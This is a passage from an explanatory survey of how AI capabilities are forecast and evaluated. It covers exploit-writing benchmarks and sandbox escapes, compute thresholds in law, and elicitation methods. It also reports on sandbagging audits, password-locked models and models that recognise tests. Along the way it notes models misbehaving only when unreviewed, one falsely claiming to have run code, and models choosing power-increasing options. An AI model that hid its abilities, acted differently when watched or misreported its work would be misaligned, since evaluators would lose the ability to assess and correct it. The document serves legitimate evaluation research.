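A recent example of such an ability is writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw, or vulnerability, in a program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Each task gives a model the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must build an exploit that retrieves a hidden code, which it can reach only by running commands it has no permission to run. A second AI system checks that the exploit used the intended flaw rather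 than an easier one.

In the main test, the models had two hours per task. The researchers switched off the programs' standard defences and the filters that normally block such requests.

| Model | Solved with the intended flaw | Hidden code retrieved by any route | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
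| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Four of the seven models solved 15 tasks or fewer, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157, about 17% of the total. As in the debate about emergence, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the intended flaws but only slightly ahead when any successful attack counted. Part of its lead may also come from prompting, because it had a file of instructions that the other models didn't get. For the last column, the researchers re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved.

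Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. It often stopped early, having judged that the flaw was impossible to exploit.

Anthropic did not set out to teach Mythos Preview to attack software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that its skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The improvements that help a model repair a flaw also help it exploit one. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

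This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. If the account is right, developers can't rule out a dangerous ability just because they never trained the model for it.

The jump looks partly like the 30-step example. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a substantial but not astonishing gain, and completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected company network.

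### Do warning signs come first?

Developers' safety plans often assume that a weaker "precursor" ability will show up before a dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the intended procedure, in which assessors choose a danger that a future model might pose, work out what a model would have to be able to do first, and test for that. If the model shows the precursor, the developer stops until suitable precautions are in place; otherwise, the developer treats the next increase in scale as safe.

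Testing for a precursor works only if no model can reach the dangerous ability without it. The tests must also bring out the precursor if the model has it, and the precursor must appear early enough to leave time for at least one test and a response before the dangerous ability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that some sequences are likely. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify the assumptions behind such tests, and propose that developers should have to state and defend them before relying on the tests.

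A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes how the warning could fail. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the interval between tests. Both abilities may also arrive together because a third improvement produces both. Better methods of training or using the model can close the gap without more compute, so a developer that schedules tests by compute alone may miss it.

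The exploit results allow a rough check. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, ExploitBench, which divides attacking V8 into 16 abilities on five levels. All the models tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further inside the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a faulty web page away from the rest of the browser. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It gained full control in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model did so on the same set-up.

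The weaker abilities did come first, which counts against the strongest form of Barnett and Thiergart's doubts, but they gave only a short warning. Cheng and colleagues write that the best models of February 2026 could "only barely" develop exploits, in simulations with most defences off. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. In March, the company had published its finding that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Readers could have taken that as reassurance, or as a sign that the model could already do the first half of the work, finding the flaws.

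ExploitBench also came out after Mythos Preview, so nobody could use its levels to make a forecast. Precursor abilities are fairly easy to identify in hindsight, but for forecasting, assessors have to choose them in advance and repeat the tests every few weeks rather than once per model generation. Even then, they can't infer from a model reaching one level how soon the next will follow.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

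Lawmakers can't wait for a reliable forecast of every ability, so they have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six in total. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses:

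6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This amount of compute is just below the threshold in the EU AI Act. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold, though the extra text would hardly make a harmless model dangerous.

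The formula is an approximation. As Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues note, it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, which is usually small. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should be the number used. The Act counts cumulative compute, which according to its recitals can include fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The developer in the example can use about 10^24 more FLOP on these steps combined before the presumption applies.

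A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex requires the Commission to consider the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can work, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

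California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 FLOP, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it. Unlike the EU, California lists no other criteria for defining a frontier model, although the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. All the jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022 happened below 10^25 FLOP, the highest at 2.5 × 10^24. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better data can lower it. In one study, training on written instructions helped only models built with around 10^23 FLOP and made smaller ones worse. Other researchers soon got this training to work in smaller models of a different design.

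In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues against fixed thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform older, larger ones thanks to better data and training methods, and a model can gain abilities after training with no change in its training compute. A threshold set to cover today's most capable models may in a few years cover many ordinary ones and miss a small model with a dangerous speciality. Hooker also argues that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and later findings by Lourie and colleagues support this. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and used alongside other measures of risk.

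In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept many of these limits but defend the thresholds as a first filter. Compute correlates with general capability, though it doesn't determine any particular ability. Developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can partly check it. Because compute is expensive, the rule leaves most small companies and researchers alone. Heim and Koessler think compute should be used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests and other evidence should determine which safeguards those models need.

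Hooker's criticism is convincing against any law that treats compute as a measure of danger, but less so against one that uses it only as a filter. No alternative is obviously better before a model exists, because there are no benchmark results or user numbers yet. The number of parameters is available in advance, but it is a worse guide. Wei and colleagues mention that DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and used similar compute, which by the formula means it was trained on about four times as much text.

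A filter's most serious errors are the dangerous models it lets through. The EU can correct some of these errors by designating a model below the threshold, but the Commission first has to find out that the model is unusually capable. To find a latent ability in a small model, somebody has to test the model even though the threshold gives them no reason to.

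## Finding out what a trained model can do

Once a model exists, assessors can give it tasks and see how it does instead of forecasting its abilities. Developers and government institutes test the most advanced models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. They call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations.

### From a threat to a conclusion

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the usual procedure. Assessors start with a threat and a way to measure it, such as how many banks criminals could break into with the model's help. They can't measure that directly, so they build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity or contains an easier part of it. For example, they might copy banking software onto an isolated computer, plant a flaw in it and ask the model to break in. They try to elicit the model's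 best performance by rewriting the prompt, adding tools, allowing more attempts and perhaps fine-tuning the model. They then score the results and infer how much the model would help criminals against real banks.

Inferring what a model can do from its test results is often the least certain step in an evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic published in November 2026. Participants used the model to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders marked their reports. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take people 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above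 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Teams said they had serious trouble with the software and tools around the model, so better software might have produced better reports.

### Why success proves more than failure

Success on a test, such as breaking into the test software, is strong evidence that a model has an ability, unless the model cheated or its training data contained the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, but warns that the monitor may miss some cases. A failure may only mean that the testers missed the right prompt or tools, so its value as evidence depends on how well they elicited the model's abilities.

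Some arithmetic shows how much it depends on this. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 80% of the time if the model has it. A model without the ability always fails. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If weaker elicitation would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, the chance after a failure is:

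(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23%

In the second case, the assessor has learned very little. But a failed test looks the same in both cases, and assessors rarely know whether their elicitation is the 80% kind or the 30% kind.

Evaluators can at least try the methods known to help. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several: prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up the task, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which these methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If this held generally, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with up to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold.

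AISI's researchers follow a checklist for elicitation experiments. They set a baseline, run a small pilot, and make sure that test answers don't leak into the material they use to improve the model. They look for gross failures, such as a model misusing a tool, and fix them before drawing conclusions. They also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. But AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A tester who completes the checklist has therefore made a serious effort, but can't be sure that no better method exists.

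### Abilities that plain prompts don't reach

A model can have an ability but not use it when asked. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed this in small image generators whose training data they fully controlled.

The researchers trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model has to be able to change colour and size separately. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and prompted them with either a plain description or an exaggerated one, which asked for a stronger blue than they wanted. They also changed the model's internal activity directly by adding the component that corresponded to a concept such as blue.

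With plain prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. With exaggerated prompts or changes to the model's internals, all five produced them from about 6,000 steps. So for about 2,000 steps in some of the runs, the model could draw the circles, but a tester using plain prompts would have concluded that it couldn't.

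The internal changes didn't work much before step 6,000, and the exaggerated prompts began to work at about the same point. This suggests that something in the model had changed by then, and that the internal changes weren't supplying the ability themselves. Park and colleagues think that the model first learns to handle colour and size separately, and only later learns to connect the prompt to what it has learned. They also took the part that processes the prompt from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. Plain prompts that worked on the fully trained model then worked on the earlier copies too, from about the point at which the other methods had started working.

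In a test with photographs of celebrities, the model did not produce images of women wearing hats from plain prompts, even after two million training steps. Changing the model's internals did produce them, with accuracy rising after about 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues studied small models learning a few simple visual concepts, and they only hypothesize that other generative models develop in the same way. The step-by-step prompt is consistent with that hypothesis. If they are right, a developer watching the usual measures during training could miss when a model gains an ability, since neither the loss nor the accuracy on plain prompts showed this in their experiments.

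### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning is one of the strongest ways to elicit an ability, but it can also teach the model a new one, which makes it harder to tell whether the model already had the ability. The difference matters because other people can probably bring out a latent ability with little data or effort, whereas teaching the model a new one takes more of both.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the two apart by how much information the model has to absorb. It uses the same loss as the scaling laws, which can be expressed in bits by taking logarithms to base 2. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, the loss is one bit, and if the probability is one eighth, the loss is three bits.

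The researchers record the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, and add these up over the first pass through the data. When training is finished, they measure the model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The excess description length is:

EDL = (total loss on the first pass) − n × (average loss after training)

Here n is the number of training examples. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training and leaves the useful information the model learned.

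Suppose training on 100 examples reduces the loss of two models from 5 bits per answer to 0.5. The first model reaches 0.5 after one example, so its total loss is 5 + 99 × 0.5 = 54.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, with an average loss of 2.75 bits, so its total loss is 275 bits and its EDL is 225 bits. An ordinary test before and after training would give the same results for both models, even though the second absorbed 50 times as much information.

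One example can be enough because it may only have to show which of the model's existing abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A worked example shows which kind of answer the user wants, but it would do little to help a model that can't add.

The experiments so far fit the theory. Donoway and colleagues found that as they used more data, the information gained per token fell steadily when they were eliciting an ability but rose at first when they were teaching one. They could also turn teaching into eliciting by first training the model on the same skill, such as multiplication, in a different notation. This cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers at random, leaving nothing useful to learn, the EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected.

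*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast across several families of models, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and complex reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a whole new skill, so most of it was presumably in the model already.

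The EDL provides something like a unit for the "modest effort" in the definition of a latent capability, but it doesn't set how much effort counts as modest. It depends on the training method, and learning the right answer format can look like learning the task. The theory so far covers only training on worked examples, and writing those examples may be difficult or dangerous if the task is designing a weapon. Some attackers could also have the resources to teach a model a new ability, so a high EDL is only partly reassuring.

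### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden ability

To find out how often elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much performance there was to recover because they could measure each model's score with the password.

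The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a complete solution. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject also tended to recover performance in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each subject.

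Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their real ability, however many demonstrations they received. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test. The problem may get worse if models surpass human experts at a task, because nobody could then write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

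Testers who can't demonstrate a task may still recognise a correct answer. In one method, researchers had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the model's ability to write code. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that it produced few correct answers to reward.

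These results may be too encouraging. The researchers added the locks by fine-tuning finished models, and such changes can be shallow. In an experiment with very small models, the ones trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock. Abilities hidden for other reasons could be even harder to bring out.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by adding an opponent. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The law firm CMS reported in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that AISI had seen models sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously.

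In the main game, a red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

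Fine-tuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than the blue team was at detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so the blue team couldn't use the improvement to tell which models were sandbagging.

A risk assessor mainly needs to know how well the model can do, and can find out without establishing why it did badly before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. The training has to be on the task where the model may be sandbagging, because fine-tuning on other tasks, where the models were not sandbagging, did not restore the hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often the method would fail, because they used only ten models, including those from a practice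 game, and a single blue team.

Fine-tuning can also help uncover hidden tendencies. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small random share of the parameters, usually between 3% and 25% of those available. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. The comparison fails if the share is so small that no model learns the behaviour, or so large that every model does.

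The team made five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. The team could not tell the models apart using ten kinds of adversarial prompt, but limited fine-tuning separated all five pairs. Using fine-tuning without the well-behaved models for comparison, the team identified the right behaviour in four of the five cases, but missed one model's habit of leaving long tasks unfinished.

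The researchers also tested a tendency that nobody had planted. Another team's large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, claim to have run code when it hadn't. With only 5% of its parameters in use, the model scored 64% as high on this behaviour as it did with all of them. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

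This is a promising way to look for a tendency without knowing what triggers it. But the auditor has to collect examples of the behaviour, and so must already suspect it, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a tendency. They tested for tendencies, so their results may not carry over to hidden abilities.

An assessor still can't reliably estimate the chance that a test would have revealed an ability if the model had it. The experiments suggest that fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the task is much more likely to reveal the ability than prompting alone.

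### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, though success at a dangerous task still shows that the model can do it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice it made, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic based this estimate on the model's internal activity. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

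### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

Regulators want some assurance that nobody will get a model to do much more than its few testers did. Redwood Research argues that a test can provide this assurance for misuse if the testers are at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model, and if the model and the conditions of its use do not change after the test.

The essay compares a red team of 100 full-time contractors with the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have better skills, and both groups can use tricks that hobbyists and researchers publish. This argument is fairly convincing for lone attackers, but it would be much less so for an intelligence agency, which may have more people, secret methods and experts in the relevant weapons.

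Evaluators therefore need to state which attackers a test result covers, and AISI uses elicitation experiments partly for this purpose. Attackers differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford. A team with its own scaffold and a large budget can do things with a model that a novice using a chatbot can't.

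The token budget can greatly affect test results. Shah (2026), in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of cyber tests. The limit made models easier to compare but understated what they could do. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments. An attacker with little skill but plenty of money might get further than the testers by letting the model work for longer.

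The conditions of use also change, for instance when someone publishes a better scaffold. Redwood Research suggests assuming that nothing changes between tests, and testing again as methods improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a worrying result, and if the developer tests often enough to catch a new method before it spreads widely. For an open-weight model, the testers would have to stand in for the entire research community for as long as people use the model, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could arrange this.

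A model might also do better in use than it did in the test, even if the user has no special skill. Fine-tuning should help, but only if the training tasks bring out the same underperformance as the test tasks and the training rewards the model for doing better. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is one of the test tasks, the training may never correct it. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, training on the wrong tasks did not help, which gives some support to this worry.

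Human demonstrations may also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training them to work like the experts could make them perform worse. People can partly make up for this by taking more time, for example spending a week demonstrating a task that an agent does in five minutes.

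Even a very capable red team makes far fewer requests than the public does after release, and some harmful outputs appear only once in many thousands of attempts.

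## Estimating rare failures from small tests

A developer may know that its model can write something dangerous and may have trained it to refuse. The assessor then has to estimate how often the model fails to refuse.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 prompts and none of the answers is harmful. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. The higher the rate, the less likely the clean result. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely, so for n tests the highest rate still allowed is the solution of:

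(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At a million queries a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million clean tests.

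The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or zero. But the limit can also be too low if the tests are not independent, as with 3,000 variations on the same 30 questions. The prompts must resemble real use. If the testers send only harmful requests, the result applies only to harmful requests, and the number of failures a day depends on how many such requests users make.

Ordinary safety tests are often smaller than this. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing, suggests roughly 1,000 different items as a minimum for a simple test with one prompt per item. Even if a model passes all 1,000, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%. A test of that size can compare two models on fairly common failures, but it can't establish that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

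### The chance behind a single answer

Testers can get more information from each prompt. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same prompt differently. A single refusal therefore shows little about how often the model would refuse.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If a query gets a harmful answer three times in 10,000 attempts, its elicitation probability is about 0.03%. Another query might have a probability of one in a trillion. A test that asks each query once would almost certainly find no harmful answer to either, even though the first is much more likely to produce one.

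The researchers use these probabilities to describe the risk of a whole deployment. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that users send, which is roughly how well the best attack works. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each of n queries once:

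aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is over 99%. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

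### Forecasting the worst query

The most dangerous query among 100,000 is probably not in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous it would be by looking at how quickly the probabilities rise among the worst queries that *are* in the test. They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can't exceed 100%.

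The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the type called the Gumbel distribution. Far out in its tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line:

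log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The share above Q is 1/n, so:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The top score therefore rises in a straight line with log n, and every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to it. (The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

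Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. These probabilities correspond to scores of −2.63 and −2.22, so a tenfold increase in queries raises the score by about 0.41. Adding this amount twice to −2.22 gives a forecast for 100,000 queries.

| Number of queries | Share of queries at or above this level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
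|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

In the test, even the worst queries produced a harmful answer only about once in 10,000 attempts. But the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about once in 60 attempts, and someone who found that query and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

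In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test rather than to two points. Ten is still a small number, so the forecast depends a good deal on which queries were in the test. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution. The researchers chose that distribution partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its forecasts are.

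### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key part of the answer. They then took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true value. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions, which had only been pre-trained.

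The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they would falsely reassure a developer. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and reads the extremes off the curve, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When used to predict the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, the Gumbel method came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

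The typical error was a factor of about 50. Given the 72% figure, a minority of forecasts were probably wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of these errors probably concern tiny probabilities, where a large factor makes little practical difference. The average absolute error was below two percentage points. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

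These figures are for a narrow definition of failure. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers. The same information in other words would be just as useful to a real user. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

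Jones and colleagues also tried the method on models that misbehave without a malicious user. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its own power. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

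None of the forecasts covered a deployment more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but their experiments can't confirm it. In one set of experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. If that continued at larger scales, the forecasts would err on the side of caution.

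### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The forecast starts from elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one directly takes many samples. If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers need tens of thousands of answers to estimate the rate, and they have to repeat this for each query.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured the risk directly, which took a lot of computation. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard test, without trying to get around the safeguards. In the first run, each model gave one "greedy" answer to each request, always picking the most likely next token. In the second, it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

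| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer that tested Llama-3.1-8B once per request would report that it handled more than 98% of requests safely, but someone who kept repeating each request could eventually get a harmful answer to about three quarters of them. Four of the models look almost equally safe in the first column but differ more in the second.

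With so many answers per request, even rare mistakes by the judge could inflate these numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have at least one harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge is more reliable than that, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama's result.

To get such estimates more cheaply, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make a copy of the model that misbehaves often, collect answers from the copy, and then correct for how much more likely the copy was to write them. For k answers, the estimate is:

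estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x) / U(x) over all answers x

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly x, and U(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy would. The researchers can calculate both from the models' token probabilities.

For example, the unsafe copy might give 500 answers, 250 of them harmful. If the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each harmful answer, P/U is 0.0002 and the estimate is (250 × 0.0002) / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Testers who sampled 500 answers from the original model would most likely have seen no harmful ones.

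To make the unsafe copy, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to the copy's activity as it writes. Harmful answers remain rare if they add too little. If they add too much, the copy writes things that the original almost never would, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. They use an automatic search to choose how much to add. They can also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or have the copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest.

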